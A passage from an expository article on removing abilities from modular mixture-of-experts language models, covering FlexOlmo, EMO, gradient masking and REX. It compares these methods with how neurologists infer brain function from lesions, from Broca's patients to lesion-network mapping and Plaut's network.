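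The fixed copy keeps the modules compatible. In a trial with four collections of text, the model averaged 46.7 on 24 tests with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

The combined model also needs a router, but nobody can train one on all the private data, so each owner trains router vectors for their own module. These start from an average of vectors that represent a sample of the owner's documents. Stacking the owners' vectors gives the complete router. During training, tokens are routed only between one module and the public experts, so Shi and colleagues add a negative bias to each module's score. A module must then outscore the public experts by a margin to receive a token.

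The full model combines the public experts with seven modules, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and runs four of the eight experts in each layer. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, ten points more than the public model. Keeping the data separate lowers performance, however. In the four-collection trial, a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for the best version of FlexOlmo, though the standard model used about twice as much computation.

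A developer withdraws a collection by deleting its experts and their router vectors. This removes the data's influence because no other parameter has changed in response to it, unless the developers used an optional step that tunes the combined router on similar public texts.

This guarantee covers the data, but the model may keep the ability. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news and scores on unrelated tests barely changed. But the public model, which has no news module, scored 76.0 for news writing and the full model scored 80.7, so deleting the module could be expected to lower the score by only about five points. Mathematics would better test whether a module is necessary for an ability, because the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. Copies of the public model that were each trained on one of the other six collections scored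 at most 13.6 in mathematics, so deleting the mathematics module would probably remove most of the ability.

### Groups that form without labels

Labelling a whole training set by subject is expensive, many texts fit several labels, and the labels fix the groups in advance. Instead of labels, ModuleFormer (2023) used an additional training objective that maximises the mutual information between tokens and experts, a measure of how much knowing the token helps to predict which experts will run. Its developers compared it only with models that had no experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the method, it did no better than a standard mixture-of-experts model, and performance fell sharply once fewer than 40 per cent of the experts remained.

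Their own model, EMO, relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually share a subject. Each layer's router computes the usual softmax values *p* for every token in a document and averages them over the document. The *d* experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, *D*. Every token has to choose from that pool, using the adjusted values

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (sum of *p*ⱼ over all experts *j* in *D*) if expert *i* is in *D*; otherwise, *q*ᵢ = 0

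The layer runs the *k* experts with the highest *q*, weights their outputs by *q*, and adds the output of one shared expert.

Suppose a layer has six routed experts, *k* is 2, and the values of *p* for the word "the" in a health article are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04. A standard model would run experts 1 and 2. If *d* is 3 and experts 1, 3 and 4 have the highest averages for the whole article, only those three are in the pool, so expert 2 is unavailable. Their values of *p* add up to 0.65, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. The layer therefore runs experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.46 and 0.31.

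In standard training, an expert can specialise in words like "the" across all subjects. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by their routing, the tokens of a health article fell mainly into a group for possessives and definite articles in their standard model, while in EMO almost all of them fell into a group for health and medicine.

The pool size used in training also affects performance. In shorter trial runs of 130 billion tokens, a fixed pool of 32 experts produced a model suited only to that number. It scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, when it kept 32 experts per layer, but 33.6 per cent when it kept all 128. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore chose a random pool size from 8 to 127 for each document. The resulting model scored 37.0 per cent with 32 experts and 38.1 per cent with all 128.

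EMO balances expert use over many documents, because balancing it over only a few would conflict with the expert pools. Training became unstable when the researchers tried this local balancing.

### How few experts are enough

The final EMO model has 1 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total, with 127 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, along with a standard model of the same design for comparison.

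With all experts available, EMO scored slightly lower than the comparison model on four of five groups of tests: 63.1 against 63.9 on nine multiple-choice tests, 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers, 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro, and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, 42.8 against 42.4. The researchers describe the two models as matched, but the versions trained on 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern on all five groups, so the pools probably reduce performance slightly. One possible reason is that several pools have to learn the same general skills, such as grammar, separately.

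The researchers then cut down both models for one subject at a time. They ranked the experts in each layer by average routing value on sample questions and deleted all but the highest-ranked. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point on average when it kept 25 per cent of its experts, and by about 3 when it kept 12.5 per cent. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points respectively. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25 per cent, a 15-point loss would leave the standard model little better than chance.

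The table gives EMO's scores before any retraining. The last column is for a model trained in the standard way on 1 trillion tokens, then with document pools on a further 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, school mathematics | Pools added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
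| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

When the pools were added late in training, the model lost 3.5 points using only a quarter of its experts. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing model partly modular without retraining it from scratch.

The poor result for the standard model seems inconsistent with the result for DeepSeek-R1, which kept nearly all of its mathematical ability with a quarter of its routed experts. The method of choosing experts doesn't explain the difference, because Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried the method that Dong and colleagues had used on DeepSeek-R1, and it helped their standard model only while many experts remained. Size is a more likely explanation, because a quarter of DeepSeek-R1 is still far larger than either of their models. Their conclusion that standard mixture-of-experts models don't support the use of small groups of experts is therefore too strong.

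EMO's groups of experts seem to contain something specific to their subjects. Random groups soon fell to chance performance as they shrank. On questions from a definite subject, EMO's groups of 32 or 8 experts matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. They did worse than such models on MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects that the researchers excluded from their averages.

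EMO's routing patterns also follow subjects more closely than the standard model's. The researchers averaged the routing values for each of 24 kinds of web page and compared the averages on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in later layers, and early layers separated subjects poorly in both models. The pools guarantee that tokens from one document will use similar experts, but training did not use labels showing which documents shared a subject.

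In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min also took a group of 32 experts, trained it further on its own, and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, though it didn't match the group working alone. Engineers may therefore be able to update one group separately.

These results are evidence that a small group of experts, together with attention and the shared expert, is enough for most of what EMO can do in a subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could also switch groups off, for instance to exclude gambling and adult content from an app for children or to restrict access to biomedical knowledge, but they leave this to future work. None of the experiments in the paper or its appendices tests whether deleting a subject's experts removes the model's ability in that subject.

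EMO's training gives some reason to doubt that it would be. Since pool sizes ranged evenly from 8 to 127, the average document could use just over half of the routed experts. Health articles must therefore have trained many experts outside the 16 that rank highest for health, as well as the shared expert and the attention layers. But during training the model seldom processed a health article without the highest-ranked experts, so it might do badly when they are first removed and recover after a little retraining, though only a removal experiment could settle this.

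### Confining an ability to chosen parameters

Removing part of a model removes an ability only if the remaining parameters have not learned it too. Developers can prevent them from learning it by leaving the relevant texts out of training, but this requires finding all of those texts, and it leaves no version of the model with the ability for users who are allowed to have it.

Cloud and colleagues proposed another approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their method multiplies the gradient from each training text by a mask that depends on the text, often one of ones and zeros. Developers can therefore let a biology text change only one part of the network, and later delete that part. Despite its name, the method needs no router and works in models without experts.

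Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters and no experts on English Wikipedia, intending to remove biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for that subject. A classifier labelled the articles, and training treated them in three ways:

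- For biology articles, the whole network made the predictions, but only the reserved part changed.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved part was off, so the rest had to manage without it.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeded normally, because some of them contained biology that the classifier had missed.

After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero. They compared the result with models trained without biology articles (weak filtering) and models trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles (strict filtering). The penalties in the table compare each model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A penalty of 99 per cent means the ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1 per cent of its training computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

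| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same computation. Masking slightly reduced general knowledge and considerably reduced knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since even weak filtering makes a model worse at related subjects.

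The last column gives the kind of comparison the durability test requires. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. After masking and deletion, the model needed as much biology text as one that had seen neither biology articles nor articles on related subjects. That was about two-thirds of the biology text used in the original training, where biology made up 3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion tokens. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million tokens.

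Masking had also made the model slightly worse at everything else, and this general damage could have slowed its relearning. To check, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model regained biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first, and then the two converged. Some of its biology knowledge had evidently survived in an easily recovered form, but most had not.

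The model's penalty on biology was already 85 per cent before the deletion. The reserved part had never become a good biology component, so much of what looks like successful removal is a failure to learn the subject. With a larger reserved part and looser masking, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after it. In that version, the reserved part is much closer to a removable component, although deleting it removes less biology than filtering does.

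### Texts that nobody labelled

Masking has an advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete, because a model trained on filtered data keeps what it learns from all the text that the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, and the model trained on it normally. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

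Once the model has learned Spanish in the reserved part from labelled texts, unlabelled Spanish texts mostly change that part too. Experts in ordinary models similarly keep receiving the kinds of tokens they have already processed. The leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest model compared had only 64 million parameters.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small feed-forward module to each layer for each restricted subject. The design has no learned router. During training, a text's label determines which module runs, and afterwards the developer switches modules on or off for each user. In a model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

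Roland and colleagues didn't strictly confine these subjects to their modules. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on a restricted subject also updated the shared parameters. Switching off a module still left the model about as poor at that module's subject as a filtered model, one trained without the subject's texts. The two remained similar after brief retraining on about half a million tokens of the subject. As the models grew, filtering out a subject's texts made a larger difference to performance on that subject but continued to make little difference on others, and the modular models closely matched the filtered ones.

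After a module is removed, a model can retain an ability even if it performs no better than a model trained on filtered data. In a test with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. A model trained without those stories reached the equivalent of 65 per cent, because stories on other topics teach most of the same language. Deleting a module can therefore remove only what the restricted texts added.

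Other researchers have extended the method to larger models that are already trained. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines unwanted behaviour to small add-on networks, called adapters, and leaves the original model unchanged. Its experiments included reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and training on examples. The largest models had 8 billion parameters in the first case and 32 billion in the second.

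### Moving existing knowledge into new experts

A developer can't confine what a finished mixture-of-experts model has already learned to particular experts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts and then delete those experts. Their method, REX, first compares how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, they copy the experts with the largest difference, which avoids copying experts that run often on all text.

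Jin and colleagues also scale down the original versions of those experts so that the copies will process the hazardous text instead. Setting the originals to zero would be simpler, but they explain that it would severely damage the model's general ability. Even the experts most closely associated with hazardous material evidently have other functions that the model needs.

Further training then separates the two kinds of knowledge. Attention, embeddings and shared experts stay fixed, while both kinds of text train the router. Among the remaining experts, hazardous text changes only the new ones. General text can't use the new experts and changes only the original ones. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually fades because nothing in this training maintains it.

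The router must also learn to avoid the new experts on general text, or the finished model would depend on them for ordinary work. One penalty therefore limits their share of the routing weight on general text and sets a minimum share on hazardous text. Another is

max(0, δ − (*s*ₖ − *h*))

where *s*ₖ is the lowest score among the original experts that would be selected for a general token, *h* is the highest score of any new expert, and δ is a margin. If *s*ₖ is 1.0, *h* is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. The new expert would not run, but its score is still too close to the cutoff.

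Finally, the developers delete the new experts. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in the parts that stayed fixed, so they then apply a light round of RMU.

Jin and colleagues report results for three open models. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting a group of experts lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points, while the MMLU score changed by less than 3 points. No other mixture-of-experts model in these studies has come as close to passing both the necessity and specificity tests. However, the training created the removable component, so the result doesn't imply that the original model had one. The final model's safety also depends on the round of RMU, not only on deletion.

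The evidence on durability is harder to interpret. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology test rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent with REX, and from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2 per cent. But under REX, developers put the hazardous experts back for this fine-tuning and delete them again before release. Those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model.

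The comparison appears to have followed that procedure. If it did, it shows that a developer can continue training a model before release without undoing the removal. It is weaker evidence about what happens when someone downloads the released model and trains it without those experts. The fine-tuning also wasn't intended to restore the hazardous knowledge, whereas Shilov and colleagues tried to restore knowledge of biology. Trying to retrain the hazardous knowledge directly into the released model would be a harder test.

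### Experts the size of a neuron

Another way to prevent an expert from handling several subjects is to make it too small to do so. Monet, a design from 2025, has about 262,000 experts, built from combinations of smaller parts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, use fewer experts but reduce each one to

*E*(*x*) = *v* × SiLU(*u* · *x*)

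where *u* and *v* are vectors and SiLU is a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative numbers and near the number itself for large positive ones. The expert responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another. A neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network does the same, so these experiments are in effect about choosing and removing single neurons.

The model has about 80 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. The router represents each token and each expert as a direction in the same 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

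Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the ten words that each of their experts promotes most strongly. For about 15 per cent of experts, the words all belonged to one clear category (for example, "before", "after" and "prior"). About 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak call their experts monosemantic by construction, but making an expert as small as possible evidently doesn't guarantee that it has one meaning.

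Removing a single expert could still have a large effect on a suitable prompt. For "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert in a late layer lowered the probability that the next word would be "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. In another experiment, barring the router from choosing an expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent, and barring one associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23 per cent. Barring the experts the researchers chose for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" made almost no difference, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

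Blocking randomly chosen experts had no effect, but those experts would seldom have run anyway. Rewriting the output vector of the expert for places is better evidence of specificity, because it lowered the probability of place words by 46 per cent and had no effect on unrelated prompts.

None of these experts was strictly necessary for its category. Removing the time expert left about two-thirds of the probability of time words, and also blocking up to 99 of its neighbours made no further difference, so other parts of the model must have supplied the remaining probability. The geometric router doesn't seem essential to these effects. When Ternovtsii and Bilak used an ordinary linear router, favouring a category's experts could raise its probability by a similar amount, although they first had to run test prompts to identify those experts.

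## What brain damage does and does not show about where functions sit

When Ternovtsii and Bilak removed an expert and saw certain words become less likely, they reasoned much as neurologists have since the 1860s. The reasoning is that if damage to region A impairs ability X, then region A normally does X. This inference has led to lasting discoveries about the brain, but also to mistakes, probably even in its most famous case.

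### Broca's two patients

In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Leborgne, a 51-year-old man who could produce only the syllable "tan". Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found damage on the surface of his left frontal lobe. Within months he found damage in about the same place in the brain of Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words after a stroke. Broca concluded that people need this part of the frontal lobe for articulate speech. Neurologists now call it Broca's area.

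Broca preserved Leborgne's and Lelong's brains without cutting them, so he could describe little beyond their surfaces. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007), in *Paul Broca's historic cases*, scanned both with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Leborgne's damage ran so deep that the left half of his brain was in places only half as wide as the right. It had destroyed the insula, cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the front and back of the brain. Lelong's stroke had spared most of what neurologists now call Broca's area, but he also had small lesions in the same bundle.

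The two men could therefore have lost their speech because of damage to the frontal cortex, the fibres or both. Broca blamed the cortex because Leborgne's illness had spread over the years, and he assumed it had begun where the damage was most obvious.

Dronkers and colleagues don't deny that Broca's area helps people speak. Patients with recent damage to that area alone are often mute or distort their words, but they usually recover within weeks. *Broca's aphasiacs*, a 2009 history of the two cases, describes the modern imaging as partly vindicating Broca.

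### Separating Broca's area from its neighbours

A stroke damages the area supplied by the blocked blood vessel, which usually includes several neighbouring regions. In *Damage to Broca’s area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of damage to each region. They studied 134 people with damage to the left frontal lobe, most of whom had had their stroke more than six months earlier. Each person described a picture for a minute, and the researchers scored the content, grammar and speed of their speech.

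Patients with more damage to the rear part of Broca's area spoke worse, but they also tended to have more damage to the white matter (the fibres connecting brain regions) near the front of the arcuate fasciculus. This tract is part of the bundle in which both of Broca's patients had lesions. When Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues took both kinds of damage into account, only the white matter damage predicted speech. The data were more than eight times as likely under a model in which damage to the rear of Broca's area had no separate effect as under one in which it did.

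They also compared three small groups with lesions of similar size. Seven patients with damage mainly to the rear of Broca's area scored 62.9 on average, just above the cutoff of 60 for impaired speech. Seven with damage mainly to the white matter averaged 55.4, and eight with damage to both averaged 55.5. The white matter therefore can't be important only because it connects Broca's area to other regions, since destroying the area should then do at least as much harm as cutting its connections.

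These groups are tiny, and a patient counted as having damage to a region if the stroke had destroyed more than 20 per cent of it. The study also can't show which fibres are responsible, because several tracts run close together there. But its results agree with the older reports of recovery. Broca's area seems to pass the necessity test for fluent speech only for the first few weeks, and to fail the durability test because speech then recovers.

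### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is damage that impairs one ability and spares another. It combines the necessity and specificity tests, at least for those two abilities. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, as in these invented scores out of 100.

| Person | Producing speech | Understanding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 95 | 95 |
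| Patient A, with frontal damage | 35 | 90 |
| Patient B, with damage further back | 88 | 40 |

Patient A alone proves little, because producing speech may be harder than understanding it. Suppose both tasks draw on one mental resource, and producing speech takes 80 per cent of a healthy person's supply while understanding it takes 50 per cent. Damage that cuts the supply to 60 per cent will impair production and spare understanding. But no reduction in that resource could cause patient B's opposite pattern. Together, the two patients show that damage can affect at least two things separately.

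The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out this reasoning in 1955, and many neuropsychologists came to treat double dissociation as the best evidence for separate components. Tim Shallice, whose 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* relies heavily on such cases, warned that double dissociations do not prove that a system has separate components. Separate components would produce them, but other kinds of system can too.

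Damage to a continuous map can produce a double dissociation. For example, damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain can blind a person to the opposite side of a scene. A patient with damage on the left and another with damage on the right show this pattern, although both halves of the cortex do the same job for different parts of the scene.

The standard example is also less clear-cut than the table. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it as lost speech production after damage to Broca's area and lost comprehension after damage to Wernicke's area, which lies further back. But the symptoms of Broca's aphasia listed by Dronkers and colleagues include trouble understanding complex grammar. Whether a patient counts as having lost only production depends partly on how hard the comprehension test is.

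### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley tested localisation by removing different amounts of cortex from rats that had learned to run mazes. The more cortex he removed, the more errors they made, especially in difficult mazes, while the location of the damage seemed to matter little. He called this mass action. He also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that within some regions any part can do the work of the others.

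Critics replied that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A larger lesion is likely to impair more of these, so errors would rise with its size even if each sense had a fixed place. Lashley later found that even rats that were already blind lost a maze habit when he removed their visual cortex. The loss of sight therefore can't fully explain his results, but this doesn't show that all of the cortex contributes equally.

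Lashley didn't think every ability was spread out this way. He found that rats needed their visual cortex to tell patterns apart. An ability as broad as running a maze tends to look more widely distributed than one of its parts.

### Damage at a distance and recovery

Regions that survive an injury may stop working normally. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* uses the term diaschisis for a loss of activity in one region when damage elsewhere suddenly cuts off its inputs. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow first described this effect. A patient tested soon after a stroke may therefore have lost abilities that depend on intact tissue far from the injury.

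The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* reports on experiments with rats and songbirds in which temporarily switching off one brain region affected other regions. Animals could lose a learned skill while the region was off, yet other animals that had permanently lost the same region could perform the skill after time to recover. The sudden loss of activity evidently disrupted other regions that could function without it once they had adjusted.

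Permanent damage can make a region look unnecessary for a job it normally does, because the brain has time to reorganise before researchers test the patient. Vaidya, Pujara and colleagues (2019), in *Lesion studies in contemporary neuroscience*, argue that permanent lesions and reversible manipulations provide different information, so neither can simply replace the other.

An ability may also survive brain damage without reorganisation, because a different set of regions could already perform the same task, much as one expert can substitute for another. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy.

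The most extreme recoveries follow operations for severe epilepsy in which surgeons remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere, usually in a child. Many of these children can walk and talk afterwards, even without the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most adults. But they usually lose half of their field of vision permanently, along with fine control of the opposite hand, so some functions can evidently move much more easily than others.

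In children who have a hemisphere removed, illness may have shifted language to the other hemisphere long before the operation, so these cases don't clearly show what a healthy brain could do with one half missing. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually have severe and lasting language problems, so the outcome depends on age as well as on the function concerned.

### The locality assumption

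Diaschisis and reorganisation both violate the assumption that the undamaged parts of the mind continue to work as they did before, which Farah (1994) calls the locality assumption in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. Without this assumption, a patient's remaining abilities don't show what the healthy system would do with one component removed, because the other components may have changed too.

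In one of Farah's examples, patients know much less about living things than about man-made objects. Damage to a separate store of knowledge about living things would explain this, but so could damage to visual knowledge, because people may know animals mainly by how they look and tools mainly by what they do. Losing visual knowledge could also weaken other knowledge about animals, such as what they eat, if recalling one kind of fact normally helps to recall the other. Farah supported the second explanation with a simulated network that had no store for living things but showed a similar pattern of loss.

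The replies mostly accepted that locality was doubtful but disagreed about what followed. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues that one can reject the assumption without accepting that knowledge is spread across many units. A component could hold only one kind of knowledge and still work differently after damage to a neighbour. This seems right, so evidence that components interact is not by itself evidence against specialised parts.

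*What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (1997) objects instead that Farah's treatment was too imprecise for anyone to evaluate her claims. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, found her case convincing but noted that she offered no alternative method. He proposed relating natural differences in people's brain anatomy to differences in their behaviour, with help from genetics. That would avoid the disruption an injury causes, though differences in anatomy can also have many causes.

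### A second lesion that reverses the first

The locality assumption fails in an experiment on cats that James Sprague reported in 1966. After he removed a large area of cortex on one side, the cats ignored objects on the opposite side. A second lesion, in the midbrain, restored their responses. Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*, revisit this "Sprague effect".

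The usual explanation involves the superior colliculi, a pair of midbrain structures that help an animal turn towards what it sees. Each covers the opposite side of the scene, and each can suppress the other. A simplified version, with invented numbers, gives the activity of each colliculus as

activity = input − ½ × (activity of the other colliculus), with a minimum of zero

Suppose each colliculus receives 2 units of input from the eyes and 4 from the cortex on its own side, and each reduces the other's activity by half its own. In a healthy cat, both settle at 4, since 6 − ½ × 4 = 4. Without the left cortex, the left colliculus receives only 2 units. The right one rises to 6 and suppresses the left one completely, so the cat ignores objects on its right. Removing the right colliculus then returns the left one to 2, which may be enough for the cat to respond to those objects again.

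After the first operation, the left cortex looks necessary for noticing objects on the right, but after the second, the cat can notice them without it. Removing the right colliculus helped because of how the parts were connected. If we used the same logic that assigned this ability to the cortex, we would wrongly conclude that the colliculus's job is to prevent the cat from noticing those objects.

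Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested more generally whether the effects of damage show where functions sit. They simulated damage to a network based on the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a deeper structure that exchanges signals with it, and applied each conventional kind of inference to the resulting losses of activity. Every kind, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

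The simulation shows that these inferences can fail in a highly connected system, but not how often they fail in patients. In a simple model of the orienting system, Young and colleagues could still work out which structures contributed to which functions by combining the effects of damage with a more formal analysis. They needed to know the connections to do this, but that knowledge was not enough on its own.

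### The dispute over lesion-network mapping

Lesion-network mapping, which researchers introduced in 2015, starts from the observation that damage in different places can cause the same symptom. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a map of functional connections, meaning regions that tend to be active together, in healthy brains. They then look for a network that the lesions share.

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method tends to find the same network for every condition. They reduced its basic version to

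map = *m*₁*C* + *m*₂*C* + … + *m*ₙ*C*

Here *C* is the table of connections, and *m*₁ to *m*ₙ mark the damaged regions of the *n* patients. Each lesion selects one or more rows of the table, and the method adds them up. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which doesn't depend on the illness. The highest values then belong to regions that are strongly connected to many others, much as the most frequently used experts can rank highest for every subject.

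When van den Heuvel and colleagues moved the lesions to random places, the resulting maps closely resembled several published ones, including those for addiction and epilepsy, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). Across 102 published maps, however, the average strength of correlation was only 0.40, which is considerable overlap for such different conditions but leaves room for real differences.

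The method's developers say they already knew of the problem. Aaron Boes told The Transmitter that his team compares patients with well-matched groups to remove shared patterns (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*). Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps were specific to each condition (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from the same table.

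A stricter version gives some support to both sides. *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared each set of lesions with 10,000 random rearrangements of it and kept only results that exceeded those from the rearrangements. Networks remained for visual deficits (centred on the visual cortex, as expected), memory loss and stuttering. No network remained for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from different conditions or for artificial lesions.

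Cui and colleagues' preprint results suggest that the method can recover real networks but that some published ones may be artefacts. The migraine result rests on only 11 brain locations, so it is weak evidence that no migraine network exists. Finding a shared network also doesn't show that damage to it will cause the symptom in a new patient. Askham notes that a 2020 study using this method failed to predict patients' difficulties after a stroke.

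### Where damage reliably removes a function

Removing a brain region sometimes removes a function, and early vision is the best example. The primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain contains a map of the visual field, and damage to one part of the map usually causes blindness in the matching part of the field. In data from 307 stroke patients, Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (*Reply*, 2025) report a much stronger statistical link between V1 and visual field loss than between any region and problems with colour, motion or contrast.

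The regions that process V1's output are harder to match with functions. Textbooks associate motion with a region called MT, but only four of the nine patients with damage there had trouble perceiving motion, and 21 of the 25 patients who had such trouble had no damage to MT. Lugtmeijer and colleagues conclude that this kind of vision depends on distributed processing. Joseph Griffis and Aaron Boes had objected that weak statistical results are not evidence against specialised regions, and that the researchers should have tested MT directly.

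If all 307 patients took the motion test, 44 per cent of those with MT damage had trouble perceiving motion, compared with about 7 per cent of the others. MT therefore seems to have a special connection with motion, even though damage to it often leaves motion perception intact. This is a more limited conclusion than either side of the debate draws. The patient whose motion blindness made the case for MT in 1983 had damage on both sides of the brain, but a stroke usually affects only one, so the surviving MT may have been enough for some of the five patients who could still perceive motion.

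Even V1 is not necessary for every use of vision. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* explains that some people with damage to V1 retain some vision in the affected part of the visual field, often without being aware of it, a condition called blindsight. Such a patient may point to a light while insisting that they can't see it, so whether the damage has removed their vision depends on whether the researcher tests pointing or awareness.

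## Lesion experiments on artificial networks and the limits of the brain comparison

When researchers damage an artificial system they already understand, they can check whether what they infer from the damage is correct. Neurologists can't check their inferences this way, because nobody has a complete account of how the brain works. In two well-known experiments on artificial systems, the usual inferences from damage were wrong.

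### A double dissociation without modules

Some people with brain damage have more trouble reading abstract words such as "fate", and others have more trouble with concrete words such as "rose". This pattern is a double dissociation, from which one would infer that each kind of word has its own component. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced the same pattern by damaging a network with no separate components for the two kinds.

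The network learned to turn a word's spelling into its meaning, a set of active features. Feed-forward connections produced a first version of the meaning, and recurrent connections, which loop back to the meaning units, then corrected it. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more.

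Suppose "rose" has 15 features and "fate" has five, and the damaged feed-forward connections deliver only 60 per cent of them. Nine features of a rose may be enough for the recurrent connections to fill in the rest, but three features of fate could fit many other words. If the recurrent connections are damaged instead, both words depend on the initial meaning produced by the feed-forward connections. Training put less pressure on that initial meaning to be accurate for "rose", because the recurrent connections usually corrected its errors.

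The damage revealed two parts with different jobs. One estimated a word's meaning and the other corrected the estimate, but both handled both kinds of word. Researchers could make the same mistake with experts. If an expert assembled rare words from their pieces, removing it might harm performance on chemistry much more than on law, even though the expert had no particular connection with chemistry.

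Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In Plaut's network, random damage to a single pathway sometimes impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and sometimes did the reverse. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes another network, with only one route and one mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve of results. A researcher who damages a thousand experts one at a time and reports the two most striking cases could likewise be reporting chance variation.

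### Donkey Kong transistors

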